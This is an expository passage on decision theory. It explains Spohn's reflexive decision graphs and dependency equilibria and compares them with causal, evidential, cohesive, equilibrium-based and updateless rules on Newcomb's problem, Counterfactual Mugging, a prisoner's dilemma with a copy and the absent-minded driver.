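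This avoids Spohn's weak point, but a one-to-one link suits a perfect predictor and would need loosening for one who errs once in a hundred games. Poellinger also accepts that the agent's act causes the predictor to fill the box, even if he filled it earlier, and concedes that this claim would not hold up as physics. A causal decision theorist will object that positing the link assumes the point in dispute. Spohn at least tries to derive the connection from causes that run forward in time.

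### Whether the result is still CDT

Spohn gives several reasons for still calling his theory causal decision theory (CDT). Every arrow in his reflexive graphs is an ordinary causal arrow. He denies that evidence about outcomes generally matters to choice, as his verdict on the smoking gene shows, and makes an exception only where the intention is itself the common cause. He also doesn't think two-boxing can define CDT, since Eells reached the same conclusion with a theory that people classify as evidential.

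Poellinger doubts this. Causal theorists often represent a choice as an intervention, which sets a variable directly and cuts it off from its usual causes. If the agent intervenes on her *act*, she cuts the arrow from the decision to the act. The prediction then stays as it was, and taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. Spohn can't allow this intervention in his reflexive graph. But if the agent only observes how her decision, her act and the prediction are correlated, Poellinger thinks the reasoning is still evidential.

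A third possibility is to intervene on the *decision*, which affects both the act and the prediction. Taking one box then comes out $979,000 ahead, by a calculation that any causal decision theorist can accept. Causal decision theorists already agree that an agent who learns of the game before the prediction should bind herself to taking one box if she can, and a decision that excludes reconsideration works like binding. On this reading, the rule is still CDT. But most causal decision theorists will reject the claim that an agent standing at the boxes made the relevant decision long ago. If she didn't, she now controls only the act, and under CDT she should take both boxes.

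### Early decisions and updateless ones

Spohn's agent and an updateless agent both take one box in Newcomb's problem, but for different reasons. For Spohn's agent, the decision is an event at a particular time that causally influences the predictor. An updateless agent doesn't need such an event, because she relies on logical dependence and a fixed prior.

A comment quoted in the same forum discussion compares Spohn's decision nodes to the "logical nodes" of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. In both theories, the theorist adds a node for the agent's decision to a causal diagram and compares what follows from each of its possible values. But Spohn's node represents a mental event at a particular time and place, while Yudkowsky's represents the output of an abstract computation.

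The difference appears when the predictor makes an exact copy of the agent on Monday, watches what the copy chooses, and fills the box accordingly, and the agent decides on Tuesday. An updateless agent's algorithm returns the same choice on Tuesday as it did in the copy on Monday. Spohn's agent can't influence the copy by deciding on Tuesday. She can influence it only if she was committed before the copying, so that the copy inherited her commitment. That is impossible if the prediction was made before she existed.

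Spohn's account is partly "plan-based", because his agent settles a later act in advance and doesn't reopen the question. But she relies on a decision she has actually made, whereas Meacham's agent follows a strategy she would have chosen from her initial credences. Spohn doesn't have to say what someone with no evidence ought to believe, because his agent can use whatever she believed when she decided. However, she must already have decided. An updateless agent who first hears of Newcomb's problem in front of the boxes can still work out what to do, because she assumes the predictor anticipated this reasoning.

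## How Spohn's reflexive graphs are reduced to an ordinary decision problem

Spohn deletes the agent's decision from the diagram she uses to choose, which leaves an arrow from her act back to the earlier prediction. His case for one-boxing depends on the exact rules for this deletion.

### Causal graphs and truncation

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows. Each variable concerns something at a particular time, such as whether the predictor expects the agent to take one box. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second, and no arrow runs backwards in time. A variable's parents are the variables that directly influence it.

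The *causal Markov condition* connects the graph with the agent's probabilities. Once she knows the values of a variable's parents, she learns nothing more about it from any other variable that it does not influence. For example, low air pressure brings rain and also lowers a barometer's reading. Someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing about the rain from the barometer. Under this condition, the probability of a complete course of events is a product with one factor for each variable V:

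p(course of events) = Π p(value of V | values of V's parents)

An observer can use the whole product to predict what someone will do, but a person who is about to act will set the value of her act herself. Spohn therefore adopts *truncation*, a procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that cuts every arrow into the act and drops the act's own factor from the product.

To see the effect in the smoking gene case, suppose half the population has the gene. Everyone with the gene gets cancer, and nobody else does. 80 per cent of people with the gene smoke, compared with 20 per cent of those without it. As before, smoking adds 1 to a person's utility and cancer subtracts 10.

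| | Chance of cancer, for an observer | Expected utility | Chance of cancer, after truncation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.8 | −7 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Abstain | 0.2 | −2 | 0.5 | −5 |

Truncation cuts the arrow from the gene to smoking, so smoking is no longer evidence of the gene, and it comes out 1 better.

### Two principles about acts

Spohn bases this treatment on two principles about the model an agent uses while she deliberates. The first, "no probabilities for acts", is that the model contains no credences about which of the available acts she will perform. The second, "acts are exogenous", is that those acts have no causes in the model. The second follows from the first, because drawing an arrow into an act requires the probability of the act given each value of its parent, and the model contains no such probabilities. Spohn agrees that acts have causes and that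 an observer can study those causes, but they do not appear in the agent's own model of her choice.

Spohn argues that credences about one's present acts play no role in deciding what to do, because an agent can predict her act only after she finds out which act is best. In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, he adds that he has never seen a decision rule that uses such credences to determine which act is best. Deliberational decision theory seems to be an exception. Johnny, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths, values pressing at 10 − 99*q*, where *q* is his credence that he will press. Pressing therefore looks worse to him as he becomes more confident that he will do it, and a model without *q* cannot represent this instability.

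The two principles imply that whatever an act does not influence is also probabilistically independent of it. Spohn treats this as the distinguishing feature of CDT. In the standard graph of Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction each influence the payoff but are not otherwise connected, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. To defend one-boxing without giving up the principles, Spohn has to derive a different graph.

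### Adding the decision to the graph

People plan and predict their own later acts, and both activities seem to conflict with the principles. Spohn argues that both require a new type of variable. Suppose he has lost his glasses. The ideal strategy would be to search the office if they are in the office and the fridge if they are in the fridge, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know where they are. He can make his acts depend only on what he believes and wants when the time comes, which Spohn calls his decision situation. He also predicts his own deliberate acts by predicting what decision situation he will be in.

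A *reflexive decision graph* therefore has three types of variable: acts, decisions and occurrences, which are everything else. Each act has exactly one parent, which is a decision, and each decision has at least one act among its effects. A single decision may settle several acts and may also influence occurrences, such as a brain scan or a prediction.

Two conditions connect this graph with an ordinary decision problem:

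- *Self-knowledge.* The agent is at the first decision in the graph, and she is certain which decision situation she is in.
- *Truncated reduction.* That decision situation is itself an ordinary decision model. It is what remains after one deletes the first decision from the reflexive graph and truncates the result.

The reduction condition solves a puzzle about self-reference. The reflexive model represents the agent's state of mind, but so does one of its variables, and a model can't contain itself. On Spohn's account, the reflexive model contains only the smaller model. It adds the agent's certainty that she is in the situation the smaller model describes, and whatever follows from this certainty.

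### The reduction, step by step

The truncated reduction has four steps:

1. Delete the first decision.
2. Draw an arrow from each of its parents to each of its effects.
3. Draw an arrow from each act it settled to each of its other effects, even if the effect came before the act.
4. Cut every arrow that leads into those acts.

This table applies the steps to Spohn's graph of Newcomb's problem and to the one he attributes to Ellery Eells. It omits the arrows from the act and the prediction to the payoff because they stay the same throughout.

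| | Spohn's graph | Eells's graph |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | decision → act; decision → prediction | unknown factor → decision → act; unknown factor → prediction |
| After steps 1 and 2 | no arrows (the decision had no parents) | unknown factor → act; unknown factor → prediction |
| After step 3 | act → prediction | no change (the decision had no other effects) |
| After step 4 | act → prediction | unknown factor → prediction |

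In Eells's reduced graph, the chance that the opaque box is full is the same whichever act the agent considers, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. In Spohn's reduced graph, the chance depends on the act, so with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, the agent gets the familiar expected values of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

Deleting a variable often leaves a misleading arrow, like this one from the act to the earlier prediction. Deleting air pressure from the weather example produces an arrow from the barometer reading to the later rain, though barometers don't cause rain. Spohn proves that, apart from one rare pattern, an arrow in a reduced graph means either that one variable influences the other, directly or through the deleted variable, or that the deleted variable was a common cause of both. The arrow from the act to the prediction always indicates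 a common cause.

The calculation also requires the agent to set aside what she knows about her own decision. If she is certain that she has decided on one box, she should be 99 per cent confident that the opaque box is full, whatever she goes on to do. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000. Two-boxing is worth only $11,000 in Spohn's calculation because he removes both the decision and her certainty about it. She judges two-boxing by how the predictor treats people who decide on both boxes, although she knows that she isn't one of them. Spohn justifies this by arguing that her belief about what she has decided results from the decision, so it cannot be one of the grounds for it.

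### Why the arrow points from the act

Step 3 is an exception to Spohn's general rule for deleting a common cause, which always draws the new arrow from the earlier effect to the later one. In Newcomb's problem, the general rule would draw the new arrow from the prediction to the act. Step 4 would then cut that arrow, and the agent would take both boxes.

Spohn makes the exception because he thinks the timing of the decision's other effects should not matter. Suppose a scanner records the agent's decision on Monday, she chooses her boxes on Wednesday, and she opens them on Friday. The predictor fills the opaque box according to the recording, on either Tuesday or Thursday, and never learns what she chose on Wednesday. Her decision influences the contents in the same way either way. But under the general rule, the new arrow would run from the contents to the act if he fills the box on Tuesday,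 and from the act to the contents if he fills it on Thursday. Truncation would remove only the Tuesday arrow, so she should take both boxes if he fills the box on Tuesday, but only one if he fills it on Thursday. Spohn sees no reason for this difference, so he draws the arrow from the act to the contents in both cases.

This is a good argument for treating the two schedules alike, but it doesn't show that the agent should take one box on both. A critic could also treat them alike by truncating *before* deleting the decision. Cutting the arrow from the decision to the act leaves the decision with only one effect, the contents of the box. Deleting the decision then creates no new arrow, and the agent takes both boxes on either schedule.

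Spohn would object that this loses the information that the act and the contents have a common cause. But he agrees that the agent should disregard that sort of information in the smoking case. He treats Newcomb's problem differently because there the common cause is the decision the agent is now making. Step 3 therefore relies on his informal claim that an agent controls her act by deciding, and that she should count everything else her decision brings about. The formal theory makes this claim precise, but anyone who rejects it has no reason to accept step 3.

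The result can also depend on which variables the agent has thought of. Suppose the decision comes before the prediction in Eells's graph. If the agent leaves out the unknown factor, the general rule replaces it with an arrow from the decision to the prediction. This turns Eells's graph into Spohn's, and the truncated reduction favours taking one box. If she includes the factor, the reduction favours taking both. Spohn accepts that causal relations in his theory are relative to a chosen set of variables, and that only a set containing every variable would be certain to remove this relativity. An agent who suspects that something earlier shaped both her decision and the prediction therefore can't settle what to do just by noticing that the two are correlated.

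### Several decisions

Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle each involve one decision and one act, so after the reduction the agent maximises expected utility. Spohn wrote in 2012 that he didn't know the right rule for graphs with several decisions, adding, "I think nobody knows."

Spohn sketched a procedure in which the agent starts with the last decision, works out the best act for each situation she might be in by then, and reasons backwards to the present, as a sophisticated chooser does. But since one decision can settle a whole series of acts, the procedure also has an element of resolute choice. For example, an agent can decide on Monday what to do on Wednesday, and she then has no Wednesday decision to predict.

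The procedure does not settle what to do when the agent's beliefs or desires may change between decisions. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn argued that she needs to rank her possible future decision situations as superior or inferior to one another. According to his *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, learning and education usually lead to a better point of view, while forgetting, addiction and brainwashing lead to a worse one. In *Reflective choice*, he argues that sophisticated choice can't deal adequately with such changes in general, and he includes in the decision rule the agent's own assessment of how favourable a change would be. Ulysses could then give little weight to what he will want under the influence of the sirens' song, because he regards that state as a bad one to choose from. Updateless decision theory has no place for such assessments, since its agents keep to their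 prior even after learning something, and learning is Spohn's standard example of an improvement.

*Reflective choice* came out of a project that Spohn has led since 2020. The University of Konstanz's *Reflexive Decision & Game Theory* page divides the subject into three parts. "Anticipatory" rationality is about planning for changes in one's decision situation, "sensitive" rationality about the side effects of being in a decision situation, and "commissive" rationality about when to decide. The project's other main product is a theory of games.

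### Dependency equilibria

Spohn first developed the reflexive theory to explain cooperation. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), he set out to show that rational players can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

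In a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices are probabilistically independent. Game theorists usually justify this by saying that neither choice influences the other. Spohn calls the inference a fallacy, because events that don't influence each other can still have a common cause. He starts instead from a joint probability distribution *p* over the pairs of acts, which may be correlated. It is a *dependency equilibrium* if every act *a* to which it gives a positive probability is at least as good for the player as any alternative *a′*, where the player evaluates each act by the probabilities conditional on that act:

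Σ p(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) · u(a′, b), summed over the other player's acts b.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this distribution is an example:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Ann defects | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Given that Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 0.75, so cooperating is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 to her. Given that she defects, he cooperates with probability 0.25, so defecting is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. The two acts are equally good for her, and the same is true for Bob.

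*Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, describes a family of such distributions. If each player cooperates with probability *x*, both acts are worth 1 + *x*. Both players defect and get 1 when *x* is 0, and both cooperate and get 2 when *x* is 1. In the latter case defecting has probability zero, so probabilities conditional on it need special treatment. Spohn obtains them as the limit of distributions in which every act has positive probability. Joint cooperation is an equilibrium if a player who considers defecting would be at most 50 per cent confident that the other cooperates.

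Robert Aumann had already introduced *correlated equilibria*, which also allow the players' choices to depend on each other. A mediator draws a pair of acts at random and tells each player only their own act. Each player then compares obeying with deviating, while holding their beliefs about the other player fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, anyone told to cooperate gains 1 by defecting, so joint defection is the only correlated equilibrium. In Spohn's theory, a player's beliefs about the other vary with the act under consideration. In Arntzenius's result, deliberation in games leads to Nash equilibria partly because he assumes that players see no correlation between their acts. Spohn and his colleagues drop that assumption and describe similar deliberation processes that can end in a dependency equilibrium.

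Spohn and colleagues prove that any outcome at least as good for every player as some dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. Individually rational players can therefore always reach an outcome that they could not all improve on. But the theory also permits very bad results. Suppose two players each get 2 if both say "high", 1 if both say "low", and nothing if they say different things. Always saying different things is an equilibrium, because each player expects to get nothing whichever word they say. The theory has no rule for choosing among equilibria, so it permits cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but doesn't require it.

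Finding dependency equilibria is harder than finding Nash equilibria in two-player games, because it involves solving quadratic equations. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022), in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, study the geometric object these equations define, which they call the Spohn variety. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria*, show that every Nash equilibrium lies on this variety.

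The theory also needs a causal explanation of the correlation. Spohn and his colleagues imagine two criminals who have worked together for years and have come to expect similar behaviour from each other. They need not give up these beliefs when the police put them in separate cells. If their shared past only shaped both decisions, the graph has the same form as Eells's, with the past as the unknown factor. The truncated reduction then leaves no arrow between the acts, and each should defect. The reduction connects the acts, and so can justify cooperation, only if one criminal's decision influences what the other does, perhaps because they could read each other's intentions before the arrest. Spohn and his colleagues appeal to interaction between the players' states of mind before they choose, which is plausible for old partners but much less so for strangers who never meet.

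### The decision node and the function node

The decision in Spohn's reflexive graphs resembles the node in functional decision theory (FDT) for the output of the agent's decision function. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, provide a notation that helps to compare the two. They give every ordinary variable an extra parent, its *mechanism*, which fixes how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, this rule influences both the act and the mechanism behind the prediction.

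In this notation, an EDT agent conditions on her act, a CDT agent intervenes on it, and an FDT agent intervenes on her decision rule, which affects the payoff through both the act and the prediction. Spohn's graph also has one node that leads to both, but that node is a single mental event, whereas a decision rule covers every observation the agent might make, including those she never makes.

FDT also treats the rule as a logical variable. If an opponent runs the agent's source code, a physical intervention on the agent's policy changes how the code compiles only in her own case, while a logical intervention changes how it compiles everywhere. In Spohn's account, a decision has only physical effects, so his agent could not influence a copy made before she decided.

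The two theories also use their nodes differently. Spohn's agent deletes her decision node instead of intervening on it, and then chooses among acts that have taken over its effects. MacDermott and colleagues describe a theory, *updateful* FDT, that they say "bears some similarity" to Spohn's. Its agent chooses a single act and takes her observations into account. They get its graph by reversing the arrow between the rule and the act, so that choosing an act logically affects the rule. In both theories, an arrow or chain of arrows that does not represent physical influence connects the agent's choice of act to the prediction. But Spohn derives his arrow from a physical common cause, while theirs represents a logical relation.

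Because Spohn's node is physical, its effects are easier to learn. An experimenter could in principle find out how often a predictor expects one-boxing from people who have decided to one-box. According to MacDermott and his colleagues, nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent could discover the effects of a logical intervention. They think this would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

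Spohn's agent still has to suppose something contrary to fact when she evaluates the choice she will reject. She could suppose that she had different beliefs or desires, but then the predictor might be responding to those differences, and the comparison would no longer show what someone with her actual beliefs and desires should decide. If she keeps her beliefs and desires fixed, and they make one-boxing rational, she has to suppose that she reasoned badly in order to evaluate two-boxing. That could at least happen to a person, whereas a fixed program cannot return a different output on the same input.

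## The rules applied to the same four problems

The differences between these theories are easiest to see when agents who follow them face the same choices. This section compares five rules: the later version of UDT, which ranks whole mappings; the evidential and causal versions of Meacham's cohesive decision theory ("evidential cohesion" and "causal cohesion"); Arntzenius's requirement that deliberation end in equilibrium; and Spohn's truncated reduction.

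The formula for causal cohesion can be read in two ways, which sometimes give different answers. On the *literal* reading, the agent supposes only that her acts agree with a strategy, and everything before them stays as it was. On the *early* reading, she supposes that she has had the strategy since the start of her life.

Meacham, Arntzenius and Spohn state only a few of these verdicts themselves. None of them discusses Counterfactual Mugging or the absent-minded driver when setting out his rule, so the verdicts on those two problems come from applying the formulas, and a defender of a rule could dispute a step in the derivation.

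### A prediction made before the agent exists

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills or empties the opaque box before the agent is born. He is right 99 per cent of the time.

Suppose the predictor had the program that a UDT agent would later run, and worked out what the program returns when it meets the two boxes. If the program returns "one box", he probably predicted that, so this mapping has an expected value of $990,000. The mapping "both boxes" has an expected value of $11,000, so she takes one box. The calculation doesn't use the date of the prediction.

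*Evidential cohesion* conditions on each strategy, which again gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The agent takes one box, as she does under UDT, but because her strategy is correlated with the prediction. The two theories can disagree if the predictor never studied her program and relied on a gene that her parents carried. Evidential cohesion still favours one box if the gene is correlated with one-boxing strategies. A UDT agent who counts only what follows from her algorithm's output has no reason to leave the $1,000.

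*Causal cohesion.* Imaging on a strategy doesn't change the agent's initial credence that the box is full, whatever that credence is, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The early reading makes no difference, because even the start of her life is too late to affect whether the box is full. Meacham does not apply his rule to this case, but the verdict matches the one he gives for CDT agents who can bind themselves.

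Under Arntzenius's rule, the agent deliberates as in Mary's version of the game, becomes certain of taking both boxes, and expects $11,000. Arntzenius gives this verdict for Newcomb's problem in general, and his reasons don't depend on the date of the prediction.

Spohn's answer depends on how early a decision can come. His 2003 paper on dependency equilibria allows the agent to place her decision as early as she likes, "in principle as early as the inception of your rationality". A predictor who acts before her birth acts before any such decision. Arrows in a reflexive graph never run backwards in time, so her decision cannot cause this prediction. Something else must explain the correlation, such as a program or a set of genes that shaped both the decision and the prediction.

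The graph then has the form that Spohn attributes to Ellery Eells, in which an earlier factor influences both the decision and the prediction. The truncated reduction of this graph favours taking both boxes.

In the ordinary problem, the agent could reach the opposite answer by leaving the earlier factor out of her graph, but that does not work here. When she deletes the factor, the general rule draws an arrow from the earlier variable to the later one, so the prediction becomes a parent of the decision. Spohn's special step, which makes arrows start from the act, applies only to the decision's *effects*, so it does not cover the prediction. Deleting the decision therefore gives an arrow from the prediction to the act, which truncation cuts. Spohn's agent must take both boxes however she draws the graph.

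Spohn does not discuss this version, but his 2003 paper is compatible with the verdict. He claims only that one-boxing fits a picture the agent *may* have of her situation, and he allows that the prediction and the decision might share an earlier cause no matter how early she decides.

The verdict is still awkward for Spohn. He gave up two-boxing partly because of a game that the agent plays once a day for a hundred days. She could win $100 million, but by the standard argument she takes both boxes every time, the predictor foresees it, and she ends up with $100,000. Spohn found this absurd. But if the predictor makes all hundred forecasts before she is born, his own theory also leaves her with $100,000.

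### Counterfactual Mugging

Omega asks for $100 after tails and would have paid $10,000 after heads to anyone it predicted would pay the $100. Assuming its predictions are perfect, a UDT agent pays, because the mapping that includes paying is worth $4,950 under her prior.

An agent who follows evidential cohesion pays for nearly the same reason. Her expected payoff under her initial credences is $4,950 given that her strategy is to pay and $0 given that it is to refuse.

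This result depends on a detail of the formula. Meacham defines CS as the proposition that the agent *will act* in accordance with the strategy. On heads nobody asks her for money, so nothing she does there conflicts with either strategy. Suppose that she starts out thinking it equally likely that she is a payer or a refuser. There are then four equally likely cases:

| | She is a payer | She is a refuser |
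|---|---|---|
| Heads | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Tails | −$100 | $0 |

If CS concerned only her actual acts, both heads cases would be consistent with both strategies. Conditioning on paying would rule out only the tails case where she refuses, leaving an average of $3,300, while conditioning on refusing would rule out only the tails case where she pays, leaving about $3,333, so she would refuse. To get the $4,950, CS has to cover what she *would* do if Omega asked. Meacham probably intends this, since he describes the players in his transparent-box game by their dispositions.

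Causal cohesion gives a different answer on each reading. On the early reading, her strategy helped cause Omega's prediction, so she pays. On the literal reading, the prediction stays fixed. Let *g* be her initial credence that Omega expects her to pay. Refusing is worth 5,000 × *g* dollars, and paying is worth $50 less because of the half chance of losing $100, so she refuses. She also refuses on the early reading if Omega made its prediction before she was born.

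Evidential cohesion and UDT can disagree when Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Meacham represents beliefs by a probability function over a space of possibilities, and on the usual understanding, mathematical facts are the same in every possibility. An agent's initial credences then give the actual digit probability 1, so she refuses to pay even under the evidential version, whereas a UDT agent pays if the digit is uncertain under her prior.

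An agent who follows Arntzenius's rule uses her present credences, and she is certain that the coin landed tails. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, whatever she believes about her own choice, so the only equilibrium is certainty that she will refuse.

What Spohn's agent does again depends on when she decided. If she first considers paying when Omega asks, her decision has one act and no side effects. Deciding to pay would lose her $100, so she refuses. If she knew of the game and decided before Omega made its prediction, her decision influenced that prediction. Deciding to pay then had an expected value of $4,950, so she decided to pay, and when the coin lands tails she hands over the money without reconsidering.

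The early decision fits Spohn's graphs only if a single act, such as "comply with any request", covers both results of the toss. If the agent expects to decide again after seeing the coin, the graph contains two decisions, and Spohn says he knows of no general rule for such graphs.

Paying after an early decision also takes what Spohn calls "commitment power", the ability to carry out a decision without reopening it. He thinks Newcomb's problem requires very little of it and the toxin puzzle a moderate amount, while resisting the sirens would take a superhuman amount. Handing over $100 for nothing seems closest to the toxin puzzle. But in the standard version of the mugging, the agent gets no warning. To have her pay there, Spohn would have to claim again that a rational person can be committed without ever having considered the matter. He calls this claim the weak part of his account of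 Newcomb's problem.

### A prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy

Overnight, a machine makes an exact copy of the agent. In the morning, the two wake in identical rooms and play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, with the same payoffs as in Spohn's example. Each wants as much as possible for herself.

Both players run the same algorithm on the same input, so under UDT the only possible results are mutual cooperation, worth 2, and mutual defection, worth 1, and the agent cooperates. Under evidential cohesion, if she follows a cooperative strategy, that is nearly conclusive evidence that the other player does too, so the values are again 2 and 1, and she cooperates.

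Causal cohesion on the literal reading leads her to defect. If *k* is her initial credence that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 2*k* and defecting is worth 2*k* + 1. On the early reading, the answer depends on whether she is the original or the copy. If she is the original, the copy inherited her strategy, so a cooperative strategy gains her 1. If she is the copy and her life began with the copying, her strategy has no influence on the original, so cooperating loses her 1. She should therefore cooperate if she is more than 50% confident that she is the original. At exactly 50%, the strategies are tied.

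Meacham's global rule is meant to coordinate different people, in this case the players Ann and Beth. Each agent looks for the best assignment of strategies to all possible agents, but ranks the assignments by her own utilities.

| Assignment | Ann gets | Beth gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| Ann defects, Beth cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Ann cooperates, Beth defects | 0 | 3 |

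The third assignment, in which Ann defects and Beth cooperates, is best by Ann's utilities, so the rule has her defect. Beth ranks the assignments by her own utilities and prefers the fourth, so she also defects, and each of them gets 1.

If Ann is certain that exact copies can't act differently, she gives the third assignment a credence of exactly zero. It then drops out if the rule conditions on assignments, because credences conditional on it are undefined. But suppose she thinks there is one chance in a billion that a stray event in someone's brain makes the two act differently. Conditional on the third assignment she still gets 3, and the rule ignores how unlikely that assignment was. For the same reason, cohesive decision theory recommends that the alcoholic go to the bar.

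UDT avoids this because it maps inputs to outputs, so two players with the same input get the same output. A global strategy can assign different strategies to Ann and Beth even if their situations are identical. If both wanted the money to go to Ann, the global rule would work as intended, with Beth cooperating and Ann defecting.

Arntzenius says that a player should treat other players as she treats states of nature. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever the copy does, so the agent ends up certain that she will defect. Arntzenius's result about Nash equilibria excludes cases where players see a correlation between their acts, as two copies would, but the verdict doesn't depend on that result. Even if the agent thinks the copy is exactly as likely to cooperate as she is, defecting is worth 1 more at every stage of her deliberation.

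Spohn has discussed the prisoner's dilemma at length, though not with copies. In a 2007 paper, he describes it as a two-sided Newcomb problem. He suggests that the players may see their decisions as "entangled" by a common cause. They can maintain the entanglement and justify cooperating, or break it and defect. But if Beth is an exact copy of Ann, she breaks the entanglement whenever Ann does, so Ann can expect only 1 from defecting.

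Spohn's theory of dependency equilibria, in which each player evaluates an act by the probabilities conditional on it, gives a firmer answer here than in the ordinary game. Joint defection is an equilibrium only if a player who considers cooperating would be at most 50 per cent confident that the other cooperates. A player facing her own copy would be almost certain that it cooperates too, so joint cooperation is the only equilibrium.

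The truncated reduction also recommends cooperation, but only if the original made up her mind before the machine copied her. In that case the copy inherited her decision, so her decision causes both acts, and cooperating is worth 2 while defecting is worth 1. If the players first decide in the morning, neither decision influences the other, and each should defect. So Spohn's theory of games recommends cooperation in a case where his theory of decisions gives no causal justification for it.

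### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced this problem in 1997. A driver is on a road with two exits, X and then Y. Leaving at X is worth 0, leaving at Y is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and she can't remember whether she has already passed one.

Suppose she continues with probability *p* at each exit. She leaves at Y with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and passes both with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

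4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

| Chance of continuing at each exit | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 1 |

The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, but on the road she seems to have a reason to change it. Under this plan she reaches X on every trip and Y on two trips in three, so when she comes to an exit she might be 60 per cent confident that it is X. If she then calculates the expected payoff for each *p*, weighting the two exits by 0.6 and 0.4, the best value of *p* is 1/3. She would therefore switch to a plan that averages only 1, even though she has learned nothing she didn't expect to learn.

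*The Absent-Minded Driver*, a LessWrong post by Dai, uses the case to argue for UDT. Dai gives the algorithm a random string as part of its input at each exit. The algorithm compares mappings from inputs to actions and chooses one that returns "exit" on a third of the possible strings, which is the best plan. Without random strings, the best mapping is to always continue, for a payoff of 1. The algorithm never calculates how likely the driver is to be at X. A commenter on the post attributes the mistaken calculation to double counting, because a trip that passes both exits includes two decisions but yields only one payoff.

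Both versions of cohesive decision theory agree with UDT here, because no predictor is involved and supposing that the driver follows a strategy settles what she does at both exits. Her credences, utilities and options are the same at X and Y, so a strategy must assign the same act to both. If her only options are to continue and to exit, she continues and gets 1. She can follow the best plan only if her options include using a suitable chance device, such as a die that she rolls at each exit. Meacham treats a problem with such a device as a different problem, so cohesive agents can randomise only when they have one.

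Arntzenius's rule yields the number 2/3 by another route. Let *c* be the driver's credence that she continues at any exit she comes to. As before, her credence that she is at X is 1/(1 + *c*). She evaluates her present act while holding fixed what she would do at the other exit:

- Continuing is worth 4 − 3*c* if she is at X and 1 if she is at Y, so on average (4 − 2*c*)/(1 + *c*).
- Exiting is worth 0 if she is at X and 4 if she is at Y, so on average 4*c*/(1 + *c*).

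Exiting looks better, by 2 to 1, if she is sure that she will continue, but continuing looks better, by 4 to 0, if she is sure that she will exit. The two acts look equally good only when *c* is 2/3. A driver who had to settle on one act would therefore face the same instability as Johnny with his button. The equilibrium rule instead gives her a stable state that matches the best plan.

However, this match depends on the driver's beliefs about her own location, which Arntzenius sets aside. Another commenter under Dai's post would split her credence evenly between X and Y on trips that pass both, which makes her credence in being at X equal to 1 − *c*/2. The equilibrium probability of continuing then moves to about 0.74, which gives an average payoff of about 1.32, slightly below the best plan's.

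Arntzenius also treats a mixed decision as a state of credence, not the use of a die. If the driver has no die and whatever moves her at the first exit also moves her at the second, she will either pass both or leave at X. If she has a 2/3 chance of being someone who continues, her average payoff is 2/3, less than she would get by always continuing.

Spohn's theory works if the driver decides before she sets off. One decision can settle several acts, so it can govern what she does at both exits. Leaving at Y and not at X would be worth 4, but she can't carry out that plan. Spohn calls the plans an agent can carry out "feasible strategies", and he holds that any mixture of feasible strategies is also feasible. The best feasible plan is to mix "always continue" and "always exit" in proportions of two to one, separately at each exit. If she chose between them only once, before the trip, with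 the same odds, she would average only 2/3.

Spohn's theory does not cover a driver who decides at an exit, because it requires an agent to know that she is at the first decision in her graph, and this driver may be at the second. Spohn mentions forgetting among the changes that a complete theory should allow for, but he does not work out such a case.

### All the verdicts

Three problems from earlier remain: the transparent boxes, the toxin puzzle and the bets on the Yankees. Only the bets need further calculation, because Arntzenius's equilibrium rule does not give the answer that he gives for CDT. For that answer, he assumed that the agent has no credences about which bet he will take, but the equilibrium rule requires them.

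Let *q* be the agent's credence that she will back the Yankees, and suppose she keeps her credences conditional on each bet fixed, as Arntzenius finds most natural. After hearing "you will win", she thinks that the Yankees will win if and only if she backs them. Backing them is then worth 3*q* − 2 dollars, and backing the Red Sox is worth 2 − 3*q* dollars. She is in equilibrium if she is certain that she will back the Yankees, which is worth $1, or certain that she will back the Red Sox, which is worth $2. Arntzenius requires the equilibrium with the highest utility, so she must be certain that she will back the Red Sox. After hearing "you will lose", her only equilibrium is a credence of 1/3 that she will back the Yankees.

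She then loses money for the same reason as the EDT agent. When the Yankees are going to win, the predictor can't truthfully say "you will win", because she would then back the Red Sox and lose. He has to say "you will lose", which comes true only if she backs the Red Sox. She therefore loses $1 in nine games out of ten, and at least 70 cents a game on average. So Arntzenius can use these bets to defend ordinary CDT against EDT, but not to defend the rule he recommends.

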